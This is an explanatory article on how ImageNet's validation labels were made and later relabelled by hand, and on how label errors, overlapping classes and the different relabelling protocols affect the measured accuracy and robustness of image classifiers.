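# Relabelling ImageNet by hand to find out what kinds of mistakes image classifiers make and how robust they are

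## What ImageNet is, how it was labelled, and what counts as a mistake

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, sorted by the kind of object they show. Researchers use it to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture and name what is in it. A classifier's score is the share of test pictures on which its answer matches the picture's label in ImageNet. That score has been the usual measure of progress in computer vision for more than a decade, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, still call it the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. Many of the labels are wrong or leave out most of what the picture shows, so several groups have relabelled the pictures by asking people again what is in them. With the new labels, researchers can tell a classifier's mistakes from errors in the original labels.

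### The challenge set and its scores

*ImageNet* (Deng et al., 2009) introduced the collection. Its categories come from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" falls under "dog". By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Relabelling mostly concerns a much smaller subset, the one used in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. Researchers usually mean this subset when they write "ImageNet".

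*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the dataset. They chose 1,000 WordNet categories as classes, none of which is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. The 2012 version, which is the one still in use, has 1,281,167 images for training models (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers have kept the test answers secret, so researchers usually score their models on the validation set (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*).

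Every validation image has one class name attached to it, its original label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a model's first answer equals the original label, so 45,000 matches out of 50,000 make 90%. The competition used a gentler rule. An image might show a strawberry and an apple while its label names only the strawberry, and a model has no way to know which of the two to name. The organisers therefore let each model give five answers and accepted the image if any of the five matched. Let Cᵢ be the original label of image i and cᵢⱼ the model's j-th answer, and let d be 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Over N images,

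top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

and top-5 accuracy is one minus this error. The rule has a price. On a picture of a single object it forgives up to four wrong answers, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that it inflates accuracy on such pictures.

### How an image got its label

ImageNet's organisers started with the labels and then searched for pictures to match. For each class, they sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they also added words from the parent categories ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into languages such as Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Every image returned by a query for whippets became a candidate only for the class "whippet".

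The organisers then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check the candidates. Each worker saw a grid of candidate images with the definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and ticked every image that contained an object of that class. The organisers wanted variety, so they told workers to tick an image even if it was cluttered, contained other objects or showed the object partly hidden. Several workers judged each image, and the organisers kept it only if a convincing majority had ticked it.

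The size of that majority depended on the class. "Burmese cat", for example, needed more votes than "cat". At least 10 workers voted on each image in a first sample from each class, and the organisers used these votes to compute how likely an image was to be good, given its votes. They then collected votes on each remaining image until this probability passed a threshold.

Validation and test images went through the same two steps up to three years after the training images, and the organisers then split them randomly between the two sets.

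The problem is that workers were asked only whether a given class, such as a whippet, was present. They did not choose between classes or know what the other 999 were. Tsipras and colleagues measured how much this matters on 10,000 validation images, 10 from each class, by asking new workers the original question about each of roughly 14 possible labels per image. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original one. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the likely ones side by side and had to pick one for each object. So the original vote was good at removing pictures unrelated to the class but poor at removing pictures of something similar. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, for example, and few people can tell them all apart. When workers could not distinguish similar classes, an image's label was the search term used to find it.

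The organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, thought the labels were clean. They checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels (0.3%). Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and put the share at about 12%. The test and validation sets come from one random split, so differences between the images cannot explain a gap that large. The two groups probably judged by different standards, since the later annotators studied similar classes together, looked up species, and revised class definitions that did not fit the images.

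### Four ways the label can mislead

**The class is not in the image.** An original label is a label error if its class is absent from the image. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture of a school bus originally labelled "passenger car". A worker shown only the words "passenger car" may well accept the label, but it looks plainly wrong next to "school bus", which is also an ImageNet class. Such errors can be common throughout a class. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but Kisel and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter of the class's training images show tigers.

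Volkov and colleagues counted more than one class in a third of the validation images. One image has the original label "computer mouse", which is correct, but they also marked a space bar, a desk, a hooded sweatshirt, a computer keyboard, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and a window shade in it. Each of these has its own ImageNet class. Under top-1 scoring, a model that answers "desk" for this image is marked wrong even though the image contains a desk.

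**Two classes can overlap or mean the same thing.** Beyer and colleagues show a picture of a portable computer originally labelled "laptop". Their annotators accepted both "laptop" and "notebook", which are separate ImageNet classes. WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that compares pictures with class names, on the training images labelled "laptop". It classified 35.8% of them as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". Nothing in the pictures shows which label is correct, so a model could do better than guessing only by picking up accidental differences between two sets of search results.

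**No ImageNet class is in the image.** *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) describes an image originally labelled "electric ray" that shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish with no class among the 1,000. This too is a label error, but choosing another class cannot fix it, because every answer a classifier could give is wrong. Such an image is useful only for testing whether a model can recognise that none of its classes fits.

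An image can have more than one of these faults. Another image from Volkov and colleagues was originally labelled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so the label is wrong and there are two right answers.

### The models

Researchers have used the new labels to re-score models of very different kinds:

- Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and EfficientNet, slide small learned filters across the image and build up larger patterns layer by layer.
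- Vision transformers, such as EVA-02, cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others.
- Self-supervised models, such as DINOv3, learn from images without labels, after which researchers usually add a simple classifier that does use labels.
- Image-text models, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn to match images with written descriptions, and they classify by finding the class name that best matches the image.
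- Multimodal language models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, take an image along with a written request and reply in words, which the tester then has to match to one of the 1,000 classes.

The groups overlap because some are named for a model's design and others for its training. DINOv3, for instance, is also a vision transformer. For relabelling, the more important difference is how much a model has learned from ImageNet's own labels. Supervised models train directly on these labels, using more than a million examples produced by the same search and vote as the validation set. They can learn the quirks of that procedure as well as what the objects look like. Image-text models and multimodal language models can classify without this training, but they lose points wherever ImageNet uses a word unusually.

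### The human benchmark of 2015

The first winning entry, in 2010, used hand-designed image features and had a top-5 error of 28.2%. In 2012 a convolutional network, AlexNet, cut that to 16.4%, and within two years nearly every team had switched to convolutional networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the later winners: GoogLeNet with 6.7% in 2014, ResNet with 3.57% in 2015 and SENet with 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

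To measure how well people do, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed one test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class, and asked for five answers. One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at roughly one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The "human error of about 5%" that people quoted for years afterwards is this one annotator's result. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8%. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not thinking of the right class.

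*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, to its authors' knowledge the first published result below the human figure. They added that this did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Caution was also sensible because the human score depends on the same labels as the model's. Of the first annotator's 76 or so mistakes, 12 were on pictures that contained several ImageNet objects, and about 5 more were due to wrong labels. Those roughly 17 images account for 1.1 percentage points of the annotator's error, more than the model's lead of 0.16 points. Most of the other mistakes were real: the annotator confused similar animals in 28 cases and overlooked that the class existed in 18.

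### Robustness and the answer key

A model is robust if it stays accurate when conditions change, such as when the light is poor, the object is lying on its side, or the picture is a drawing. Researchers usually test this by comparing a model's scores on standard and unusual images. But the scores alone don't show whether a drop comes from the model's mistakes or from errors in the labels. Suppose a model names the object correctly in 95% of the pictures in both sets, but the labels are wrong for 5% of the standard pictures and 15% of the unusual ones. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors and its answers never match a wrong label, it will score about 90% on the standard set and 81% on the unusual one. The model would seem fragile, even though the whole drop comes from the labels.

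The ImageNet class "canoe" is a real example of this. All 50 of its validation images show kayaks, and ImageNet has no "kayak" class. OpenCLIP got 48% of these images right when Kisel and colleagues gave it the class name "canoe", and 100% when they changed the name to "kayak". Someone who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that the model was bad at recognising small boats.

Faulty labels can also raise a model's score. If a photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", a model that wrongly answers "pier" is marked correct. The model may have learned this error in training. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows a different photograph, whose original label "suspension bridge" is correct, that EVA-02 and two EfficientNet models all call a pier. The paper does not trace the cause, but training images of suspension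 bridges labelled "pier" would be enough to produce the error.

Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in pictures with several objects. Pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often include a military uniform, which has its own class and tends to look like the main object to people. Models still predict "pickelhaube" and score well. For 650 of 2,156 images with several objects, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the original label. On these images, the models still matched the label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Part of their accuracy comes from having learned how ImageNet tends to label things, which may be useless on pictures from anywhere else.

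The labels also affect comparisons between kinds of model. Kisel and colleagues corrected the labels for 625 classes and rescored 13 models. The multimodal language model PaliGemma 2 gained 10.8 percentage points, while EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet labels, lost 0.1. EVA-02 still scored 90.0% on the corrected labels, against 47.9% for PaliGemma 2, so the labels explain some of the gap between them, but most of it remains.

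An answer is therefore an apparent mistake if it is wrong according to the labels in use, and a genuine mistake if informed people who look at the picture judge it wrong. "Desk" for the picture with the computer mouse is only an apparent mistake, and it is correct under multi-label accuracy, which accepts any class that relabelling found in the image. "Pier" for a suspension bridge is a genuine mistake, but if the original label is also "pier", a reviewer who checks only apparent mistakes will miss it.

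## Designing a relabelling: the question, the candidate labels and the annotators

To relabel ImageNet by hand, researchers must decide what to ask annotators, which classes to ask about, and who the annotators will be. Four groups relabelled validation images in 2020 and 2021, and each made different choices. These choices can affect whether a picture ends up with one label, several or none.

### The question

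ImageNet's original workers judged one class at a time, without seeing the alternatives. Tsipras and colleagues repeated that task on 10,000 validation images and then asked a different question about the same images, so their study shows how much the labels depend on the question.

The researchers began with the presence question, which they copied from the original procedure. Crowd workers saw a grid of 48 images and ticked those that contained a given class. At least five images in each grid had that class as their original label and served as controls. The researchers threw out a grid if the worker ticked fewer than 40% of the controls, and dropped ten workers who did much worse than that on at least half of their grids. Nine workers judged each grid. A label's selection frequency for an image is the share of workers who accepted it, so a label that six of the nine accepted has a selection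 frequency of 0.67.

For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected some other label at least as often as the original, and for more than 70% they selected another label at least half as often. Images with several objects explain only part of this, because workers often accepted as many as ten classes for an image in which they saw a single object.

For the choice question, which came next, nine workers saw one image at a time with a short list of possible labels. They picked one label for each distinct object and marked the main object. If they were unsure which of two labels fit an object, they had to choose the more likely one. Parts counted as separate objects, so a worker could pick both "car" and "car wheel".

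The researchers then combined nine sets of answers. Suppose one worker picks "soccer ball" and "Scotch terrier" for a picture, and another picks "soccer ball" and "toy terrier". Both saw two objects, and neither picked both terrier labels, so these are probably different names for the same dog. The researchers looked for the grouping that best separated labels that a single worker had picked together. They treated each group as one object and named it by its most popular label.

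By this method, 2,156 of the 10,000 images contain objects from at least two classes. Workers chose the original label for the main object in only about 80% of images, although it was always on their list.

The choice question, unlike the presence question, makes people compare similar classes, but they may not know enough to tell those classes apart. A worker who must choose between two terriers and knows neither will guess, and nine such guesses are still combined into a label. The labels from this study are therefore weak evidence that a model is wrong about dog breeds and other fine distinctions.

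### What models learn from the old question

Tsipras and colleagues used the new labels to test whether models had learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. Top-1 accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on pictures with several objects than on the rest. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers counted the label of any object in the picture as correct, so the models had mostly been naming an object that was there.

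Even so, the models beat a random choice among the objects at matching the original label, and Beyer and colleagues measured this advantage class by class. They imagined a guesser that knows every correct label for an image and picks one at random. If image i has kᵢ correct labels, the guesser matches the original label with probability 1/kᵢ, and its expected accuracy on a class with n images is

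(1/n) Σᵢ 1/kᵢ

For "desktop computer" this comes to 29.9%, because most of the pictures also show a monitor and a keyboard. Two strong models scored 71.1% on the class, and even VGG-16, a network from 2014, scored 60.0%. Beyer and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from learning the biases in its labels.

The prominence of the labelled object could explain some of this. Someone who searches for "desktop computer" will mostly find pictures in which the computer is prominent, so a model that names the most prominent object would also beat the random guesser. The better evidence is the 650 images on which most of Tsipras and colleagues' workers chose a main object other than the original label, because prominence can't explain the models' success there.

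For some pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", workers often accepted both names for pictures of either class. The models still did well on some of these pairs, probably because the search engines had returned fairly clean results for each name. On others, no model did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart. The search results for these pairs had mixed the two classes and workers could not separate them, so the training and validation images were mixed too. A higher score on such a pair might only mean that a model had fitted this mixture more closely.

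### The candidate labels

The ideal question would be "which of the 1,000 classes are in this picture?" Having one person check every class for each of the 50,000 images would take 50 million judgements. At five seconds each, that is about 69,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work. Asking people to name classes from memory doesn't work either. The second annotator in Russakovsky and colleagues' human benchmark often failed to think of the right class even with the full list on the screen.

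All four groups therefore used image classifiers to draw up a shorter list. One model's top prediction may be wrong, but the combined predictions of several different models usually include most of the plausible classes. A list's recall is the share of the correct classes that it includes, and its precision is the share of its classes that are correct. Adding models raises recall but lowers precision, and gives the annotators more classes to check.

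Beyer and colleagues were the only group to tune this trade-off explicitly. Their relabelling is called ReaL, short for "Reassessed Labels", and covers the whole validation set. They began with 19 models and put three kinds of candidate on the list for each image:

- the original label;
- each model's first answer;
- any further class to which a model gave an unusually high score, meaning one of its 150,000 highest scores over all images and classes, unless the class came up only once.

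This produced about 13 candidates per image. Five computer vision experts labelled 256 images from these lists, and the researchers then tried every subset of the 19 models to find the one with the highest precision that kept recall above 97%. The best subset had six models and a recall of 97.1%. Using it raised precision from 14.6% to 28.3% and shortened the list to 7.4 candidates per image.

The recall figure means that the six models found nearly all the correct classes that the 19 models had found. It doesn't account for correct classes that all 19 missed, and the 256 images can't be used to estimate how many there were, because the experts chose only from classes the 19 had proposed.

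Beyer and colleagues saved even more work by keeping the original label, without showing the image to anyone, wherever all the models agreed with it. This cut the number of images to check from 50,000 to 24,889. Most of the labels they skipped are probably right, but the rule also keeps errors that all the models have learned from ImageNet. If a suspension bridge is labelled "pier" and every model predicts "pier", nobody will check it. The rule also leaves any second object in these images unlabelled.

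Tsipras and colleagues took candidate labels from the five highest-ranked answers of ten models, ranging from the weak AlexNet to the much stronger EfficientNet-B7. Together with the original label, this gave about 14 candidates per image, too many to compare at once, so they used the presence question as a filter. They always kept the original label, along with every label that at least half of the workers had accepted. They also kept labels with less support if they were more than five steps from the original in WordNet's hierarchy, since a distant class probably names a different object. If fewer than five labels remained, they added the next most popular ones, and they cut most longer lists to six. They asked the choice question for 6,761 of the 10,000 images, skipping those where the original label had more than twice the support of any other.

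*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) took only the top prediction from each model but used 72 models, published between 2012 and 2018. It covered 20,000 validation images and 20,683 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that four of the six authors had built earlier by following the original procedure. The models produced about 4.5 different candidate labels per image, or 182,597 in total. Such a list contains few absurd candidates, but it can miss small objects, because a coffee mug on a crowded desk is included only if at least one model ranks it first.

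### Crowd workers and experts

ReaL's annotators were crowd workers. Each task showed one image with up to eight candidate labels. For each label, the worker answered "yes" or "no" if at least 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. Five workers did each of the 37,988 tasks.

Beyer and colleagues combined the five workers' answers with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates which labels are correct and, at the same time, how often each worker makes each kind of error. A majority vote would count all five equally, although some workers are careful and others say yes to almost anything. Suppose a careful worker says yes to 90% of the classes that are present and to 5% of those that are absent. A yes from this worker multiplies the odds that the class is present by 0.90/0.05, or 18. If a lax worker says yes to 95% of present classes and 60% of absent ones, a yes multiplies the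 odds by only about 1.6. Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the method starts from a rough guess at the correct labels, works out each worker's rates from it, uses the rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

A simple majority vote had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 71.8% against the experts' labels, so it missed more than a quarter of the labels the experts accepted. The weighted method did better. For animals, Beyer and colleagues also counted the original label as a sixth vote, because many of the original images came from expert websites and the crowd workers were unsure about species. This was sensible, but it means ReaL is not an independent check of the original animal labels.

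The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 images because no candidate label had enough support. Some of these contain no ImageNet class, but ReImageNet, a later relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, found only 1,886 such images in the whole validation set. By that count, at least 1,277 of the discarded images do have a correct label. If these are harder than average, which seems likely since the workers couldn't agree on an answer, a model's score on ReaL will be a little too high.

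Shankar and colleagues judged the answers themselves. After reading up on the differences between similar classes, three of them spent three months marking each of the 182,597 answers as correct or incorrect. They accepted every correct name for an object, so an African elephant with tusks could also be labelled "tusker", which is a separate ImageNet class. They could not decide which labels were correct for some pictures, such as one of a shore that might belong to a lake or to the sea. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images.

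The annotators also wrote a labelling guide of about 400 pages, with entries for 431 classes, that lists the features that distinguish similar classes. A judge with 20 years' experience of dog competitions helped them with the hardest breeds. They put the guide together after the three-month review, while training for a later test of human accuracy, so some of the earlier labels conflict with it. When they rechecked 2,000 of the images, they changed existing labels on 239, which they attributed to knowing much more about fine distinctions by then.

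Experts are better than crowd workers at fine distinctions. Majority votes cancel out random slips, but they can't correct a mistake that most workers share, as Volkov and colleagues point out. They cite research on bird photographs in which a single expert label was more accurate than the average of ten crowd labels. The problem also grows as models improve. Tsipras and colleagues' workers were almost as likely to accept a strong model's answer as the original label, even when the two differed. Once that happens, crowd workers can no longer tell whether the next model is better.

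### Flagging suspicious labels first

A cheaper approach is to have an algorithm pick out the labels that look wrong and show people only those. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten datasets, including ImageNet's validation set. Their algorithm, confident learning, compares each label with the probabilities that a model gives to all the classes. For ImageNet they used ResNet-50, which had not trained on the validation images. Write pⱼ(x) for the probability that the model gives to class j on image x. The algorithm has four steps:

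1. For each class j, compute a threshold tⱼ, the average of pⱼ(x) over all images labelled j. This is how confident the model usually is about the class.
2. For each pair of classes, count the images that have label i but for which pⱼ(x) is at least tⱼ. Call this number Cᵢⱼ. An image that passes several thresholds counts only for the class with the highest probability.
3. Scale each row of counts so that it adds up to the number of images labelled i, then divide by the total number of images, n. The result, Qᵢⱼ, estimates the share of all images that have label i but really belong to class j.
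4. Add up all the Qᵢⱼ in which i and j differ. This sum, ρ, is the estimated share of wrong labels. Flag the ρn images with the lowest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class.

In a hypothetical set of 100 images, 50 are labelled "pier" and 50 "suspension bridge". The thresholds are 0.7 for piers and 0.8 for bridges. Of the images labelled "pier", 36 pass the pier threshold, 4 pass the bridge threshold and 10 pass neither. Scaling 36 and 4 up to a total of 50 gives 45 and 5. If no image labelled "suspension bridge" passes the pier threshold, the estimate is 5 wrong labels in 100, so ρ is 5% and the algorithm flags the five images with the lowest margins. An image labelled "pier" with probabilities of 0.15 for "pier" and 0.82 for "suspension bridge" has a margin of −0.67 and would be among the first flagged.

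Each class has its own threshold, so the algorithm doesn't flag a whole class just because the model's confidence in it is always low. The algorithm assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular picture. This is a simplification, since an odd photograph of a tiger is surely more likely to be mislabelled than a typical one. The algorithm also relies on the model's predictions, and it flagged a correctly labelled close-up of part of an old sewing machine, for example. Wrong labels that it misses are harder to notice. If the model has learned to classify suspension bridges as piers, the algorithm won't flag a suspension bridge labelled "pier".

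The algorithm flagged 5,440 validation images. Five crowd workers looked at each one, next to example pictures of two classes: the original label and the model's preferred alternative. They could choose either class, both or neither. If at least three chose the original label alone, it stood. This happened for 2,524 images. The other 2,916, or 5.83% of the validation set, counted as errors:

| Workers' verdict | Images |
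|---|---|
| The model's alternative is right | 1,428 |
| Both labels are right | 597 |
| Neither label is right | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |

ImageNet's error rate is often quoted as 5.83%, but this includes 597 images with both labels, in which the original class is in the picture and the label is only incomplete. Workers agreed that the original class was absent in only 1,721 images, or 3.4% of the set.

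But the algorithm also missed many problem images. Northcutt and colleagues, with the help of an experienced data labeller, reviewed up to one flagged and one unflagged image from every class, without knowing which was which. They found problems in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Since nearly nine-tenths of the validation set was unflagged, they concluded that the true figure is closer to 20%. This again includes images with two correct labels. The original class was absent from 28% of the flagged images and 6.9% of the unflagged ones, which implies roughly 9% of the whole set. That is not far from the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found by checking every image, so much of the apparent disagreement between 6%, 12% and 20% comes from what each group counted as an error and how many images it checked.

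The same review also compared crowd workers with more careful reviewers. Workers spent about 5 seconds on an image and the reviewers 67. The workers found label errors in 42.2% of the flagged images (leaving out images without a majority) and the reviewers in 41.4%. But the reviewers rejected both the original label and the model's suggestion for 99 of the 934 flagged images, and the workers for only 53. One of these images shows a camel spider originally labelled "tick". The model suggested "scorpion", and the workers accepted it. A camel spider is neither, but it looks more like a scorpion than a tick. People who are offered only two classes tend to settle for the less wrong one, much as the original workers settled for the single class they were shown.

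### One image under each protocol

In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a yellow school bus in a street, with a traffic light above it and a parking meter half hidden by a tree. Its original label is "passenger car". Most models rank "school bus" first, and a few rank "minibus" or "passenger car" first. Several include "traffic light" in their top five predictions, and none includes "parking meter".

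| Protocol | Classes that people judge | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original vote | passenger car | passenger car |
| Tsipras and colleagues | passenger car, school bus, minibus, traffic light | school bus, traffic light |
| Beyer and colleagues | passenger car, school bus, minibus, and traffic light if the models score it highly enough | school bus, perhaps traffic light |
| Shankar and colleagues | passenger car, school bus, minibus | school bus |
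| Northcutt and colleagues | passenger car, school bus | school bus |

All four relabellings would probably correct the original error. They differ on the traffic light, so a model that answers "traffic light" would be right under one set of labels and wrong under another.

If every model had learned to predict "passenger car" for such pictures, Beyer and colleagues would have kept the label without checking it, and confident learning would not have flagged it. Shankar and colleagues would have reviewed the prediction and rejected it, but they would have had no other candidate to accept. Only the top-five lists used by Tsipras and colleagues would be likely to include "school bus", as some model's second or third prediction.

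### Correct classes that no model proposed

The parking meter is missing from every row of the table. No model proposed it, so nobody checked it, and a later model that predicts "parking meter" will be marked wrong for a correct answer. This is the main weakness of using models to draw up the list, and it gets worse with time because newer models identify objects that older ones missed.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) measured the effect. They scored a large vision transformer on the labels of Shankar and colleagues and found 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 of these, the model gave an answer that none of the 72 earlier models had given, so the earlier reviewers had never considered it. A panel of five reviewed all 221 and decided that in 140 the new answer was correct or the existing label was faulty. About a fifth of the model's apparent mistakes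 were therefore due to gaps or faults in the labels, which were found only because people reviewed the new answers.

Shankar and colleagues had run into the same problem when they tested people. Their labels covered only classes that models had named, which would have put the human participants at a disadvantage. So they also reviewed the human answers, mixing them with model answers so that the reviewers would not know whose answers they were judging. This second review added labels to 531 of 2,000 images. Some of the additions may reflect the reviewers' better knowledge, but there were enough to suggest that the models' first answers had missed many valid labels.

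A candidate list can favour the models that helped to draw it up, because people have already checked their answers. A correct answer from any other model may be missing from the list and be counted as a mistake. A fair comparison therefore requires people to review every unchecked answer from every model before counting any of them as mistakes. For a strong model this is a few hundred images, which a small panel can manage.

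Another remedy is to take candidates from a different kind of model. In a 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues, trained annotators relabelled images with the top 20 model predictions on the screen as a memory aid. The researchers then selected images on which GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, disagreed with the new labels. The annotators reviewed these images with the answers of GPT-4o and another model shown alongside the old and new labels, without knowing where each came from. In about half of these cases, they replaced their label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it. The rate for the whole set would be much lower, since these were the disputed images, but careful annotators had still missed a striking amount.

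Showing people a model's answers can also sway them. An annotator who sees the suggestion "minibus" may label a van as a minibus. Volkov and colleagues hid the source of each suggestion and made the suggestions optional, but still list this influence as a limitation of their work. Researchers could measure the effect by having some annotators label the same images without suggestions.

### Cost and consistency

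Flagging is by far the cheapest design. Northcutt and colleagues spent $1,623 on crowd workers for all ten of their datasets. Tsipras and colleagues paid $0.20 per grid and $0.08 per choice task, which comes to about $11,800 for 10,000 images if they paid for every task. Expert time is much more expensive. At 67 seconds an image, one person would need about 930 hours to go through the validation set once, just choosing between two labels for each image.

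How much a more expensive method helps depends on the purpose. Flagging finds many clear errors quickly, so it is a good first pass over an unchecked dataset. It is a poor way to estimate the total number of errors unless someone also reviews a random sample of the unflagged images. Crowd workers who choose from a list of labels can identify the everyday objects in a picture at a reasonable price. Species and breeds, and the last few hundred mistakes of a strong model, need annotators who have studied the classes.

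One advantage of crowd labels is consistency. Every worker follows the same short instructions, and the researchers can measure how much the answers vary. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis with five workers per image instead of nine, the results hardly changed. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Experts can discuss a hard case and write down a rule for the next one, though another panel might not share their conventions.

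Relabelling studies often disagree with one another. In their 2024 review, Kisel and colleagues found that more than one study had examined 57.2% of the validation images, but that the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the validation set, so they disagreed on about two in five of the images they shared. Volkov and colleagues report that the share of images with several labels is 14.9% in ReaL, 18.3% in the labels of Shankar and colleagues, 21.6% in those of Tsipras and colleagues, and 33.3% in their own. The studies cover different numbers of images, but the samples are large, so most of the spread must come from the methods.

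Kisel and colleagues attribute the disagreements between the relabellings to the groups' different methods and different readings of the class definitions. For example, Shankar and colleagues accept both "African elephant" and "tusker" for the same animal. Tsipras and colleagues told their workers to choose one label per object, so one of these two correct answers counts as a mistake under their labels.

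## Fixing class definitions and checking annotators in ReImageNet

Annotators who see the same African elephant can disagree about whether to accept the label "tusker", because two ImageNet classes fit the animal and there is no rule for choosing between them. More votes or more careful annotators can't settle this until someone decides what the classes mean. Volkov and colleagues, who published ReImageNet, a relabelling of all 50,000 validation images, in August 2026, had their annotators decide this before labelling anything. The project grew out of a 2024 review of ImageNet's faults by the same research group, at the Czech Technical University in Prague.

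### Classes that nobody can apply consistently

ImageNet classes can overlap in ways that WordNet's hierarchy doesn't record. For the 2024 review, Kisel and colleagues took the classes on which a strong classifier made many errors, clustered them by computer and went through the clusters by hand. They ended up with 151 problem classes in 48 groups, related in four ways:

- One class includes another. Every bathtub is also a "tub".
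- One object is part of another. Most computer keyboards have a space bar, and almost every sports car has a "car wheel".
- Two names mean the same thing to most people, such as "sunglasses" and "sunglass".
- Two objects usually appear together, such as a microphone and a stage.

OpenCLIP classified 73.5% of the validation images from these classes correctly, compared with 86.6% for the other classes. Overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the researchers started from classes with high error rates, and some of those are hard even without overlap.

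Some class definitions don't match the images. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the images show ordinary sunglasses. Annotators will disagree about nearly all of them if some follow the definition and others follow the images. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain spikes of grain, but most of its images show corn. WordNet also has two entries for "tiger cat", one for a striped domestic cat and one for a wild cat of Central and South America. ImageNet uses the entry for the domestic cat, but its images also include wild cats.

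A definition that suits the validation images may not suit the training images. The training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, while the validation images show kayaks, so no narrow definition fits both. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, while the training images show many different planetariums. A model's score on this class therefore depends largely on whether it recognises that building.

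Duplicate images make the inconsistency easy to see. Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of validation images that match pixel for pixel, and in every pair the two copies have different original labels. Another 797 validation images also appear in the training set under a different label. The organisers had apparently removed duplicates only within each class. A model that gives the same answer to both copies must get at least one wrong under top-1 scoring. Removing all these duplicates from the validation set raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points for OpenCLIP and 1.0 for EfficientNetV2.

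### An expert looks at weasels

Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel four classes of similar animals from the weasel family to see how bad the labels could be. Each class has 50 validation images.

| Original label | Correct | What many of the other images show |
|---|---|---|
| Weasel | 44% | Polecats (16%), domestic ferrets (10%), minks, otters and badgers (6% each) |
| Mink | 68% | Animals too unclear to identify (30%) |
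| Polecat | 32% | Domestic ferrets (40%) |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% | Domestic ferrets (80%) |

Some of these labels are wrong because the original workers didn't know the animals. Domestic ferrets descend from European polecats and can interbreed with them, so even experts sometimes struggle to tell the two apart. Other labels are wrong only under some definitions. WordNet defines a weasel as a small carnivorous mammal with short legs and a long body and neck, which could cover all four classes. Americans often use "weasel" for the whole family, while the British use it for a few small species.

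The black-footed ferret is an endangered wild animal, but its WordNet entry also lists "ferret", which most people use for the pet, as a synonym. Only one of the class's 50 images shows the wild species, so 49 labels are wrong under the original class name. Kisel and colleagues (2026) renamed the class "domestic ferret", which makes about 40 labels correct. The error rate falls from 98% to about 20%, although the images and the expert's judgements are the same. Any figure for ImageNet's label errors therefore depends on which class definitions the annotators used.

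### How ReImageNet's annotators worked

Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50. None was a professional in the fields the hardest classes require, but some were dog or car enthusiasts, and the researchers tried to assign people classes that interested them. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project and needed a basic understanding of machine learning, because renaming a class affects how models score on it.

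The work had six parts:

1. **Learning the rules for overlaps.** If one class includes another, annotators chose the more specific one and the software added the broader one, so an "agaric" is automatically also a "mushroom". They labelled both a keyboard and its space bar. For near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook", they picked one name and used it consistently. They then practised on difficult classes, and those who fell short of a set standard got feedback and more practice.
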